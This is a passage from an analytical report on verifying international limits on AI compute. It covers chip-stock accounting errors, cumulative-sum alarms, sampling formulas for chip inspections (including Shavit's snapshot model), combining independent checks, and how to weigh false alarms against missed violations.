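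Koopmanschap and Barten start from production and get a larger number of unlocated chips. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, they can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They think investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million untraced, or 5% of the total. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

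It isn't a strict limit, because a chip's owner can be known even when its location isn't. The 50,000 processors missing from Megaspeed's sites, for example, had a known buyer. But a million untraced chips are probably spread over many owners and countries, and no single government could gather them all. For its lower percentages, the AI Futures Project also assumes that the United States has spent time preparing for the deal, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten use existing records.

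These figures are all estimates, not measurements. Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, said in *Plan A* (2026) that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. The 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that the true figure is above 1.4%. The group gives no detection probability or false-alarm probability for "unambiguous evidence", so its estimate isn't directly comparable with a smallest detectable diversion. If 1.4% did correspond to 3.29σ, the implied standard error would be about 0.4% of the world's compute, much smaller than that of any public estimate today.

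### What would narrow the error

Because errors combine as squares, the largest one accounts for most of the total uncertainty. In the invented country above, a perfect closing count would reduce the smallest detectable diversion only from 93,000 to 92,000 H100e, while halving the error in the opening stock would reduce it to 74,000. Inspectors who spend most of their effort recounting declared chips may therefore do little to reduce the smallest diversion they can detect.

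A more accurate count of the opening stock requires better records of production and sales. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international registry to which chip makers would report their production, specifications and sales. Auditors would compare the entries with factory logs, customs and shipping documents, and purchase data from large cloud companies. A chip that left the factory but never reached a registered buyer would show up as a discrepancy between these records. For old chips, the auditors would depend on whatever records companies had kept.

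Scher and colleagues suggest that states could declare their largest sites first. Sites with more than 100,000 H100e would have to register within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 within the next 30. The inspector would then establish most of the opening stock early, while intelligence agencies improved their ability to find smaller sites. The draft treaty would require only a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of individual chips, partly because Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once states have catalogued their clusters. That expectation may be optimistic given the million untraced chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, although investigators could find many of them in clusters.

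To reduce the error from resale, Grunewald and Fist would require companies to notify the US government whenever a controlled chip is exported or re-exported or changes owner. CSET's researchers reviewed five categories of methods for checking a chip's location afterwards. They found that only physical inspections and one form of geolocation were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough. That form measures how long signals take to travel between the chip and trusted servers. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the signal method. But Feldgoise told Tavenner that the method has serious limitations and that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling it would deter.

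Estimating the stock from electricity use is likely to become less accurate. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in chips' performance per watt of about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a building that draws 10 megawatts and holds about 10,000 H100e today could hold about 26,000 two years later with the same power draw. An inspector who knew the power draw but not the age of the chips could be wrong by a factor of 2.6.

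Tracking chips early would help more than most technical improvements. Suppose a million of the world's 20 million H100e are untraceable today, and the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. If states start tracking every new chip now, the untraceable million will be less than 1% of the stock in two years. If they wait two years and 5% of the stock is still untraceable, that will be almost seven million H100e.

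### Adding up small discrepancies

A violator might remove chips gradually, so that each period's difference stays below the alarm threshold. Inspectors can respond by adding up the differences over time, but how well this works depends on the type of error. The table assumes a standard error of 5,000 H100e in the first quarter and shows the smallest total diversion that an inspector could detect after longer periods, with a 5% false alarm probability and a 95% detection probability.

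| Source of error | After 1 quarter | After 4 quarters | After 16 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in counting the stock | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Independent errors in arrivals and retirements | 16,000 | 33,000 | 66,000 |
| The same error in arrivals or retirements every quarter | 16,000 | 66,000 | 263,000 |

Counting mistakes mostly cancel out when quarterly balances are added together. If the inspector misses 3,000 chips in March, that quarter's balance overstates the number missing by 3,000. The June balance starts from the low March count, so it understates the number missing by 3,000. Only the errors in the first and last counts affect the sum, so a thief who takes a few chips every quarter will eventually be caught.

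The total error from independent mistakes in counting arrivals and retirements grows with the square root of time, while the number of chips lost to a steady theft grows in proportion to time, so the theft eventually exceeds the error, but slowly. A repeated error is much worse because it accumulates as fast as the theft. If the inspector overestimates how many chips survive by the same amount every quarter, an honest state will appear to be stealing steadily, and further counting will not distinguish the two explanations. The inspector would have to examine broken chips to find out how often chips fail.

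A simple sum also has the disadvantage that years of old errors can hide a theft that began recently. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a cumulative sum test in 1954 that deals with this. The inspector adds each new difference to a running total, subtracts a fixed allowance and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative:

new total = the larger of zero and (old total + this quarter's difference − allowance)

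Suppose the allowance is 2,500 H100e and the inspector raises an alarm when the running total exceeds 20,000. If the differences over six quarters are 8,000, −3,000, 9,000, 6,000, 7,000 and 10,000, the running totals are 5,500, 0, 6,500, 10,000, 14,500 and 22,000. The alarm goes off in the sixth quarter, although no single difference would be very unusual if σ is 5,000.

With independent errors of that size, an honest state would trigger this alarm about once every 84 years on average. A state that removed 5,000 H100e every quarter would trigger it after about eight quarters, by which time it would have taken about 42,000 H100e. A test applied to each quarter separately, with the same false-alarm rate, would need about 25 quarters to detect the removals, and the state would have taken about 125,000 by then.

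## How many chips inspectors must sample

Checking every chip on a declared list would be accurate but slow. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimates that an inspector needs less than ten minutes to check one chip's serial number and look for tampering. At ten minutes each, two million chips would take about 190 inspectors a year. A random sample takes far less work, because a serious violation usually involves many chips and inspectors only have to find one.

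### The basic rule

Suppose a share *f* of the chips on the list is missing or misused, and an inspector picks one chip at random. The chance that it is a bad one is *f*. If the inspection of a bad chip exposes it with probability *d*, a single inspection reveals the violation with probability *fd* and reveals nothing with probability 1 − *fd*. After *n* independent inspections, the chance that all of them have revealed nothing is (1 − *fd*)ⁿ, so:

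detection probability = 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ

Solving for *n* gives the number of inspections needed for a detection probability *p*:

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *fd*)

| Share of bad chips (*f*) | Chance that inspecting one exposes it (*d*) | Detection probability (*p*) | Inspections (*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 90% | 230 |
| 1% | 1 | 99% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 90% | 2,302 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 90% | 460 |

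When *f* is small, *n* is about 2.3/*fd* for 90% detection and 4.6/*fd* for 99%. Raising the detection probability from 90% to 99% therefore doubles the work, while looking for a violation a tenth as large multiplies it by ten. Negotiators would affect the inspectors' workload much more by changing the size of the violation to be detected than by changing the detection probability.

In practice, *d* may be well below 1. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment from that year alleging that smugglers staged an inspection with non-working replicas of servers they had already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to read the equipment's labels and also test whether it works.

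The rule also assumes that each bad chip inspected gives an independent chance of detection. But a replica that fools an inspector once may fool the same inspector every time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the inspectors' method can recognise replicas at all. According to the table, 460 inspections would then give a 90% chance of detection, but the true chance is just under 50%, and more inspections would barely raise it.

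The total number of chips doesn't appear in the rule, because a random pick has a 1% chance of hitting a bad chip whether the list has ten thousand chips or ten million. The total matters slightly in practice, since inspectors would not check the same chip twice, and each good chip they rule out makes the next pick a little more likely to be bad. If *N* chips are on the list, *M* of them are bad and *d* is 1, the exact formula is:

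detection probability = 1 − [(*N* − *M*)/*N*] × [(*N* − *M* − 1)/(*N* − 1)] × … × [(*N* − *M* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)]

If *d* is below 1, the chance of finding nothing is the average of (1 − *d*)ᵏ over all possible samples, where *k* is the number of bad chips in the sample.

| Chips on the list | Bad chips (1%) | Inspections for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 205 |
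| 10,000 | 100 | 227 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 230 |
| 20 million | 200,000 | 230 |

The simple rule is accurate enough for any large list, and it errs on the side of too many inspections.

But 1% is a different number of chips in every row, and a dangerous project needs a certain amount of computing power however long the list is. If the number of bad chips stays fixed, *f* falls as the list grows, and the sample has to grow in proportion to the list. CNAS's proposal for enforcing American export controls fixes the number at 10,000 missing chips. CNAS calculates that a 90% chance of noticing that many missing from a million requires 229 inspections (rounded down). It wants that assurance every six months, which comes to about 460 inspections a year, or one chip in 2,000. With ten million chips, the United States would need about 5,000 inspections a year.

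This would still be cheap. CNAS estimates an annual cost of $10.9 million for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000, since most of the money would pay for staff who are needed in either case. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also concludes that random audits of a chip register would probably be enough to catch diversion, because a data centre capable of a frontier training run needs so many chips. That argument is weaker for treaties that aim to prevent much smaller runs.

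### Shavit's model

To detect forbidden use of declared chips, inspectors need records of what the chips did. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for chips to keep such records and calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine.

At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would copy the part of the neural network in the chip's memory. It would also store a hash of this snapshot, a short fingerprint that practically no other snapshot would match. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the network. For each hash, the developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to the matching snapshot, and inspectors could then check whether the run broke the rules.

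A single chip from a forbidden run can therefore expose the whole run. Inspectors would examine the sampled chips physically, because a state that owns a chip could defeat its firmware but would find it hard to hide the damage. The number they need is Shavit's Equation 1:

*s* ≥ [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − (*H*/*aTC*)(1 − e^(−λ*Tₘ*)))] × *Tₘ*/*T*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Shavit's examples |
|---|---|---|
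| *s* | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | The result |
| *p* | Required detection probability | 90% |
| *H* | Size of the training run, in FLOP | Varies |
| *a* | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹, an H100 at full speed |
| *T* | Length of the training run, in days | 365 |
| *Tₘ* | Length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 |
| *C* | Number of chips the owner has | 1,000 to 10 million |
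| λ (Shavit's *f*) | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

The large fraction repeats the basic rule. A run of *H* FLOP that lasts *T* days needs at least *H*/*aT* chips, so *H*/*aTC* is the share of the owner's chips that take part. The expression 1 − e^(−λ*Tₘ*) replaces *d* because it is the chance that a participating chip has saved at least one snapshot during the period. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, this chance is 95% for a 30-day period. At one every hundred days, it would be only 26%, and inspectors would have to sample almost four times as many chips. The final factor, *Tₘ*/*T*, divides the sampling among the rounds of inspection that take place during a long run.

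GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is one of Shavit's examples. Ten H100s at full speed could repeat its training in a year. If an owner has 1,000 chips, those ten are 1% of the total, and inspectors would need 230 inspections a year if every chip had a snapshot. Because only 95% do, Shavit's formula gives 243. The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to sample each year for other runs and owners. PaLM is from Google, and Chinchilla is from its subsidiary DeepMind. The last three rows are projections for larger models trained in the same way as Chinchilla.

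| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed for a year | Owner has 1,000 chips | Owner has 100,000 | Owner has 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 × 10²³ | 19 | 132 | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
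| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

The guarantee covers only runs of at least 2*H*. A snapshot from the first *H* FLOP doesn't show that a run exceeded *H*, since the developer could have stopped there, so inspectors have to find one from the second half. To catch a run as it reaches the legal limit, they have to set *H* at half the limit, which doubles the number of inspections.

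An owner gains little by using fewer chips for longer. Using half as many chips halves the share of chips involved in the run, but the run takes twice as long, so inspectors have twice as many chances to detect it. Shavit calculates that even a run 100 times as long would lower the detection probability by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either, because the run still takes the same number of chip-days and so leaves the same number of snapshots, spread across more chips.

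Shavit also estimated how many inspectors the whole world would need. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and aimed for a 90% probability of detecting a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its completion. This would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, which is more plausible when owners bring them to a central place, the world would need about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

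A thousand chips a year is only about four per working day, and CNAS assumes the same capacity for each of its inspection offices. Shavit's 232 people would only check chips. Somebody would also have to examine the training transcripts, and Shavit describes how to do that as an open technical problem.

### The same calculation for 2026

The table updates Shavit's numbers using Epoch AI's estimate of the world stock, about 20 million H100e. It keeps his other assumptions and treats all the chips as H100s with a single owner. The last column assumes that chips reach only 40% of their full speed in practice. The forbidden project then needs more chips, so inspectors can sample fewer to detect it.

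| Training run | FLOP | Inspections a year at full speed | Inspections a year at 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 1,530,000 | 611,000 |
| Roughly the run in Shavit's staffing estimate | 10²⁵ | 153,000 | 61,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3,060 | 1,220 |
| Largest run in December 2026, if the trend held | 5 × 10²⁷ | 305 | 122 |

At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector, three inspectors could do the sampling for a run the size of Grok 4's. Enforcing a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1,500 inspectors, more than five times as many as the IAEA had in 2021, and they would have to examine almost 8% of the world's chips every year. An inspectorate of that size may still be affordable for a treaty that its supporters consider vital.

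These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Most of the estimates for individual chips in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have 90% intervals that span about that much. Shavit also counted 16-bit operations, but *AI Chip Sales* reports that major developers now often train with 8-bit arithmetic. Chips can usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so a forbidden project would need half as many chips, and inspectors would have to sample twice as many.

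The number of inspections needed will also change over time. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and the world's stock of compute 2.6-fold, the largest run will occupy a growing share of all chips, and the inspections needed to catch it will fall by about half each year. But catching a project that reaches a fixed level of capability will get much harder, because Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. With the stock also growing 2.6-fold, the number of inspections would grow about 26-fold a year. A project that requires 3,060 inspections today would require about 80,000 a year from now.

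The number of inspections needed also depends on how many chips each country has. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That is roughly 14.4 million and 2 million H100e. To detect a run the size of Grok 4's with 90% probability, inspectors would need about 305 inspections a year in China and 2,200 in the United States. If the two governments agreed on 305 each, following the equal quotas of START, the detection probability would be 90% in China but only 27% in the United States, so China would have good reason to reject the quota.

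In an earlier estimate, Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considered whether sampling would remain practical in a world with far more chips. Assuming 2.5 billion chips and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting the violation. By Baker's rough count, the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year in its physical inventories, plus 25,000 seals. The upper estimate is several times that workload, but Baker argues that a world able to buy so many chips would be rich enough to pay for the inspections.

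### A complete list and access to every chip

Sampling a declared list cannot find undeclared chips, because *f* is zero however many the state has hidden. A list drawn from manufacturers' records would help, because the inspector could then ask to see a chip that the state had left out. Baker also suggests picking chips in a server room and looking them up on the list. This can find undeclared chips at declared sites but not at undeclared ones.

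Inspectors must also choose at random from every chip on the list. Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt from logging, for example those that run climate models or belong to small research projects for which the rules would be too burdensome. His guarantee covers only the chips that inspectors may monitor. If 5% of the world's stock, or a million H100e, were exempt, those chips could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months, and none of them would appear in the sample. Military sites closed to inspectors would create the same problem.

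Inspectors must also be able to see a chosen chip promptly. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to an American embassy, consulate or commercial office. They expect little disruption, since a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that engineers replaced about nine in every 2,000 each year because of faults. CNAS's inspections would add one more chip per 2,000 each year.

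The short deadline makes it hard to bring a smuggled chip back from another country in time. But under a treaty between the United States and China, a hidden site would probably be in the same country as the declared one. If the chip arrived on time, inspectors would then know that the state still had it but not where it had been the day before, so *d* would be lower unless the chip also kept a log or inspectors checked it in place.

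Owners will sometimes say that a chip is broken or has just left the building. Baker proposes that owners hold each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on, so that inspectors can count on finding it. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

Several owners might also pool their chips, perhaps on their government's orders. Suppose ten companies have 100,000 chips each and a forbidden project needs 10,000. An inspector who audits one company, and expects it to supply all the project's chips, would look for a share of 10% and need only 22 inspections. If each company instead contributes 1,000 chips, the share is 1% and those 22 inspections have just a 20% chance of detecting the project. Making 22 inspections at each of the ten companies raises the chance to 89%. Shavit therefore proposes monitoring all owners continuously as if they were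 one, although this takes many more inspections than auditing a single suspect.

### Chips that share a rack or a site

Visiting a data centre takes time, so inspectors will be tempted to check many chips on each visit, which statisticians call clustered sampling. This weakens the basic rule, because chips in the same place tend to be good or bad together. If a state removes whole racks, an inspector who has found one chip in its place learns very little by checking the others in that rack. To find a violation that affects 1% of racks, inspectors need to look into 230 racks, and checking 70 chips in each instead of one barely raises their chance of finding it.

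Stratified sampling instead divides the chips into groups, such as sites, and takes some from every group. The table compares the methods for a state with a million chips split equally among 100 sites, where 10,000 of the chips are bad and inspectors check 300.

| How inspectors choose 300 chips | All bad chips at one site | Ten sites with 10% bad | Every site with 1% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole list | 95% | 95% | 95% |
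| Clustered: 30 chips at each of 10 random sites | 10% | 65% | 95% |
| Stratified: 3 chips at each of 100 sites | 100% | 96% | 95% |

Clustered sampling needs the fewest trips, but it is likely to miss a violation concentrated at a few sites, and a state that knows the method can concentrate its violation that way. Stratified sampling does at least as well as a simple random sample of the same size if each site's share of the inspections matches its share of the chips, but inspectors have to visit all 100 sites. If owners send in the chosen chips instead, inspectors can use either a random or a stratified sample without travelling.

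Visits can still be efficient if inspectors count every chip at a site, because detection then doesn't depend on picking the right one. Grunewald estimates in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. If each of those 420 inspections covered only one chip, any given chip would have a 0.04% chance of selection, so the estimate must rely on auditors noticing discrepancies across a site. Grunewald puts the cost at $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about $3,000 per inspection, compared with the $200 per chip, before fixed costs, that CNAS allows for its mail-in scheme.

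Inspectors should also sample more powerful chips at a higher rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google, with the combined computing power of two million H100s, so each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. Suppose a country has a million H100s and 400,000 of these faster chips, and a forbidden project uses 8,000 of the faster ones. The project has 1% of the country's computing power but only 0.57% of its chips, so a simple random sample would need 402 inspections for a 90% chance of detection. If inspectors make each faster chip 2.5 times as likely to be chosen as an H100, they need only 230.

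CNAS would also inspect trusted cloud companies less often than riskier buyers. This could save a lot of work, because five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Inspecting trusted companies less is reasonable when looking for smugglers but risky in a treaty, since a government planning a violation may be able to use its most trusted companies. Suppose 700,000 of a million chips belong to trusted companies, and inspectors make 460 inspections a year. If they spread the inspections evenly across all the chips, they have a 99% chance of detecting the loss of 10,000 chips from the trusted group. If they make only 100 of the inspections in that group, the chance falls to 76%.

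### Sampling computations

Inspectors can also sample the work that chips do. In Shavit's scheme, they would pick segments of a training transcript, and a computer that both sides trust would repeat them. The computer would start from one saved version of the network, repeat the training steps and report whether the result was close enough to the next saved version. The inspectors would never see the developer's data or network. If a transcript has 10,000 segments and 1% are false, the computer has to repeat 227 of them for a 90% chance of finding a false one. If only one segment is false, it has to repeat 9,000 for the same chance.

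The same method could check that a data centre is only running finished models for customers, not training new ones. If the operator sets aside 1% of its computing power for repeating work, and repeating a computation takes ten times as much computing power as the original, inspectors can check about one computation in a thousand. On average, they would catch the first forbidden computation after roughly a thousand had taken place. They would have a 90% chance of catching at least one of the first 2,302, the same number as in the basic rule with *f* at 0.1%.

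Whether a thousand is too many depends on how large each computation is. A model that uses a trillion parameters for every token (a word or part of a word) needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. A thousand such answers would take 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or two millionths of the 10²⁴ FLOP in a banned training run. A project that split the banned run into pieces the size of one answer would need 500 million of them, and inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching it even if they checked only one piece in 217 million. But if each piece could be as large as 10²¹ FLOP, a thousand would complete the run. An agreement that relied on this method would therefore have to cap the size of each computation.

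Developers who don't want anyone to repeat their work, even on a trusted computer, could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a program ran correctly without revealing its secret inputs. Such proofs need far more computing than the original work. If proving a token takes a million times as much computing as producing it, an operator that reserves 0.1% of its computing power for proofs can prove one token in a billion. About a billion forbidden tokens would then pass before inspectors could expect to catch one. For the same model, that is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of the banned run. If proving a token also meant proving the 10,000 tokens before it, the amount would rise to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit.

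Repeating a computation doesn't show whether the program was allowed, so inspectors also need something like a list of approved programs and models. Unrecorded work can't appear in the sample, and neither can an undeclared chip.

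## Combining several sources of evidence, and the problem of false alarms

To find undeclared data centres, inspectors would need evidence such as satellite images, electricity records and tips from employees. The value of each extra source depends on which kinds of violation it can help detect and how often it raises a false alarm.

### Checks on the same route

Suppose a state can break an agreement in only one way, and three independent checks have a 40%, 30% and 50% chance of detecting it. The state escapes only if all three miss, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21%. Together the checks have a 79% chance of detecting the violation, although none of them does better than a coin toss alone. In general:

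combined detection probability = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₖ*)

Baker and colleagues propose this kind of redundancy, with six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that intercept network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and all were fully independent, the chance that at least one would detect it would be about 98%.

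### Checks on different routes

Baker and colleagues point out that when a violator can choose between routes, the overall chance of detection is only about as high as the chance on the least guarded route. The table gives an invented example in which the inspector has the resources for one more check, with a 50% chance of detection.

| Route | Detection now | Extra check on forbidden use | Extra check on undeclared chips | Extra check on all routes |
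|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden use of declared chips | 79% | 90% | 79% | 90% |
| Removal of declared chips | 84% | 84% | 84% | 92% |
| Undeclared chips | 30% | 30% | 65% | 65% |
| Overall | 30% | 30% | 65% | 65% |

Adding another check on forbidden use does not change the overall detection probability. Whistleblower programmes are attractive partly because they can cover every route at once, so the inspector doesn't have to know which one is weakest.

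Baker and colleagues state two exceptions to the weakest-route rule. A state may accept a higher risk of detection if the weakest route is too expensive or too slow. For example, if using undeclared chips carries a 40% risk of detection but collecting them takes three years, a state in a hurry might use declared chips at a 50% risk. The overall detection probability would then be 50%, which is higher than the 40% minimum.

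The other exception is a violation spread over several routes, which may be easier or harder to detect. Suppose two routes each have a 50% chance of detection for the full violation, and the state puts half of it on each. If inspectors use random samples, the chance of detection on each route falls to 29%, but the combined chance is still 50%. If they instead compare a count with an alarm threshold, as in a material balance with a 5% false-alarm probability, the chance on each route falls to about 21% and the combined chance to 37%. Splitting the violation therefore helps the state only against the threshold check.

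The rule also assumes that the state knows which route is weakest. If two routes have detection probabilities of 40% and 90% and the state can't tell which is which, it faces an average detection risk of 65%. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the checks so that outsiders can test them, and keeping others confidential.

### When checks fail together

Like Milburn and Watman's estimate for Soviet missile programmes, these combined figures assume that the checks fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose the three checks above still detect 40%, 30% and 50% of violations on average, but share a flaw that sometimes disables all of them.

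| Chance that the shared flaw disables all three | Combined detection probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 79% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 40% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the three checks together are no better than the best one alone. If there were a 10% chance that a shared flaw would defeat all six layers, the combined detection probability could not exceed 90%.

The technical layers could realistically share flaws because, as Baker and colleagues note, they all depend on secure hardware and software, often from suppliers the inspector doesn't trust. Inspectors can reduce this risk by running their analysis on their own equipment and comparing results from different manufacturers' devices.

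The three layers that rely on people also share a weakness, which is that a small, loyal group is hard to penetrate. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of revealing a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of staff a project needs, though some people would probably still have to manage it and maintain the data centres. Assuming independence also overstates the chance of a revelation, because a government would choose people for their loyalty.

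A violator can further reduce its chance of being caught by choosing when to act. Suppose the checks have a 90% chance of detecting a violation half the time and a 20% chance the other half. The average is 55%, but a state that can tell which period it is in will act only when the chance is 20%.

### More checks, more false alarms

Each additional check also increases the chance of falsely accusing an honest state. If three independent checks each have a 5% false-alarm probability, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. If inspectors repeat all three every month, an honest state has an 84% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

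The inspector can reduce false alarms by making the thresholds stricter or by requiring several checks to agree. The table shows how much this lowers the probability of detection for the same three checks, assuming independent, normally distributed errors.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Detection probability | False-alarm probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any one check exceeds its threshold | 79% | 14% |
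| Any one check exceeds a stricter threshold | 56% | 5% |
| At least two checks exceed their original thresholds | 35% | 0.7% |
| All three checks exceed their original thresholds | 6% | 0.01% |
| A weighted sum of the three readings exceeds a threshold | 78% | 5% |

Once the false-alarm probability is back at 5%, three separate alarms detect 56% of violations, only slightly more than the 50% detected by the best check alone. The weighted sum does much better because it uses readings just below the threshold, which the other rules discard. It gives more weight to the checks where a violation would have the largest effect relative to the normal error.

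A government can add up power readings and chip counts in this way, but it has no comparable scale for a tip from an engineer. Errors with a common cause are also a problem. If a faulty software update sets off two checks at once, a rule that requires two alarms does little to protect an honest state.

### What an alarm or silence shows

A 5% false-alarm probability doesn't mean that an alarm is 95% likely to be right. How likely it is to be right depends on how common violations were to begin with. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival has a covert project, and its monitoring has an 80% detection probability and a 5% false-alarm probability. Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve a covert project, and 40 of those would set off the alarm. Of the 950 honest cases, 47.5 would set it off too. The chance that an alarm is genuine is therefore:

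P(covert project, given an alarm) = 40 / (40 + 47.5) ≈ 46%

The absence of an alarm is also evidence. Ten covert projects and 902.5 honest cases would produce no alarm, so the probability of a covert project falls from 5% to about 1% when there is none. If the detection probability were only 30%, it would fall only to 3.7%.

Two governments can read the same alarm very differently if they started with different suspicions.

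| Probability before monitoring | After silence | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 14% | 72% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 46% | 93% |
| 20% | 5% | 80% | 98% |

A second alarm from the same faulty sensor would add almost nothing. The government should also count the checks that raised no alarm. If the starting probability is 5%, an alarm from one check and none from an equally good independent check raise it to about 15%. A government that counts only the alarm will be three times as confident as it should be.

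### Can a single flag be proof?

In 2026, researchers who design monitoring systems for AI chips discussed whether one failed check should count as proof of a violation. The argument for this is that an inspector needs to catch a state's covert project only once, so random checks of a tiny share of the work could be enough.

But an inspector who repeats a declared computation and gets a different result can't tell the cause from the mismatch alone. The state may have lied, a chip may have made an error, or the inspector's software may have misjudged an unusual case. The checks lose much of their deterrent effect if a state can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement won't last long if the inspector treats every malfunction as cheating. American officials' overconfidence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion is a warning about acting on ambiguous evidence.

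Memory errors are one of the less plausible innocent explanations for a mismatch. Baker and colleagues cite two studies, one that found up to one memory error per billion hours of a device's operation and another that found up to 30. At the higher rate, 100,000 chips would produce at most about 26 errors a year, and an inspector who repeats one computation in a thousand would rarely come across any of them. Differences in rounding are a more likely cause, because computers can get slightly different totals when they add the same numbers in a different order. Baker and colleagues identified this and other sources of variation, and think developers could remove them with fairly simple changes. Doing so before an agreement starts would make any later mismatch more incriminating.

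A hypothetical example shows how much the background error rate matters. An inspector repeats 1,000 pieces of declared work each month, and one honest piece in 10,000 fails to match.

| Mismatches needed in a month | Chance of accusing an honest state within a year | Monthly detection if 1% of the work is false | Monthly detection if 0.1% is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | Over 99% | 67% |
| 2 | 5% | Over 99% | 30% |
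| 3 | 0.2% | Over 99% | 10% |

A single mismatch would be a terrible standard of proof. Requiring three would leave the chance of detecting a large violation almost unchanged, but would reduce the chance of detecting a small one much more. For one flag to raise the estimated probability of a violation from 5% to 95%, a check with an 80% detection probability would need a false-alarm probability of about 0.2%. A well-tested technical check might achieve that, but only trials on compliant data centres could show whether it does. The number of false alarms in those trials could serve as an agreed allowance, above which the inspector would investigate.

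### Acting on ambiguous evidence

Most alarms will probably be neither clear malfunctions nor clear violations. Covert projects should be rare if the agreement works at all, so false alarms will make up a large share of the total. A careful violator will also try to keep its violations within the range of normal errors. Baker and colleagues add that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies may produce only suggestive evidence. They suggest paying whistleblowers only when someone can confirm the allegation independently, because rewards could encourage false allegations.

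The right point at which to act depends on the cost of each mistake. If *F* is the cost of acting against an honest state and *M* is the cost of failing to act against a violator, a government should act when:

probability of a violation > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed violation would be nine times as harmful as a false accusation, the government should act when the probability of a violation exceeds 10%, so a 46% probability after an alarm is enough. If the two would be equally harmful, it should wait until the probability exceeds 50%. A government that fears superintelligence will set *M* very high and so will tolerate many false accusations, which its rival may regard as harassment.

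*F* is much smaller for a request for clarification than for sanctions, so a government can start with a mild response and escalate as the probability of a violation rises. Baker and colleagues propose that, after requesting clarification, inspectors increase their sampling rate at the suspicious site or interview more of its staff. This works well when the extra checks are independent. If an investigation has a 90% chance of confirming a real violation and a 2% chance of reporting one that didn't occur, a positive finding would raise the 46% probability to 97%, and a negative finding would lower it to 8%.

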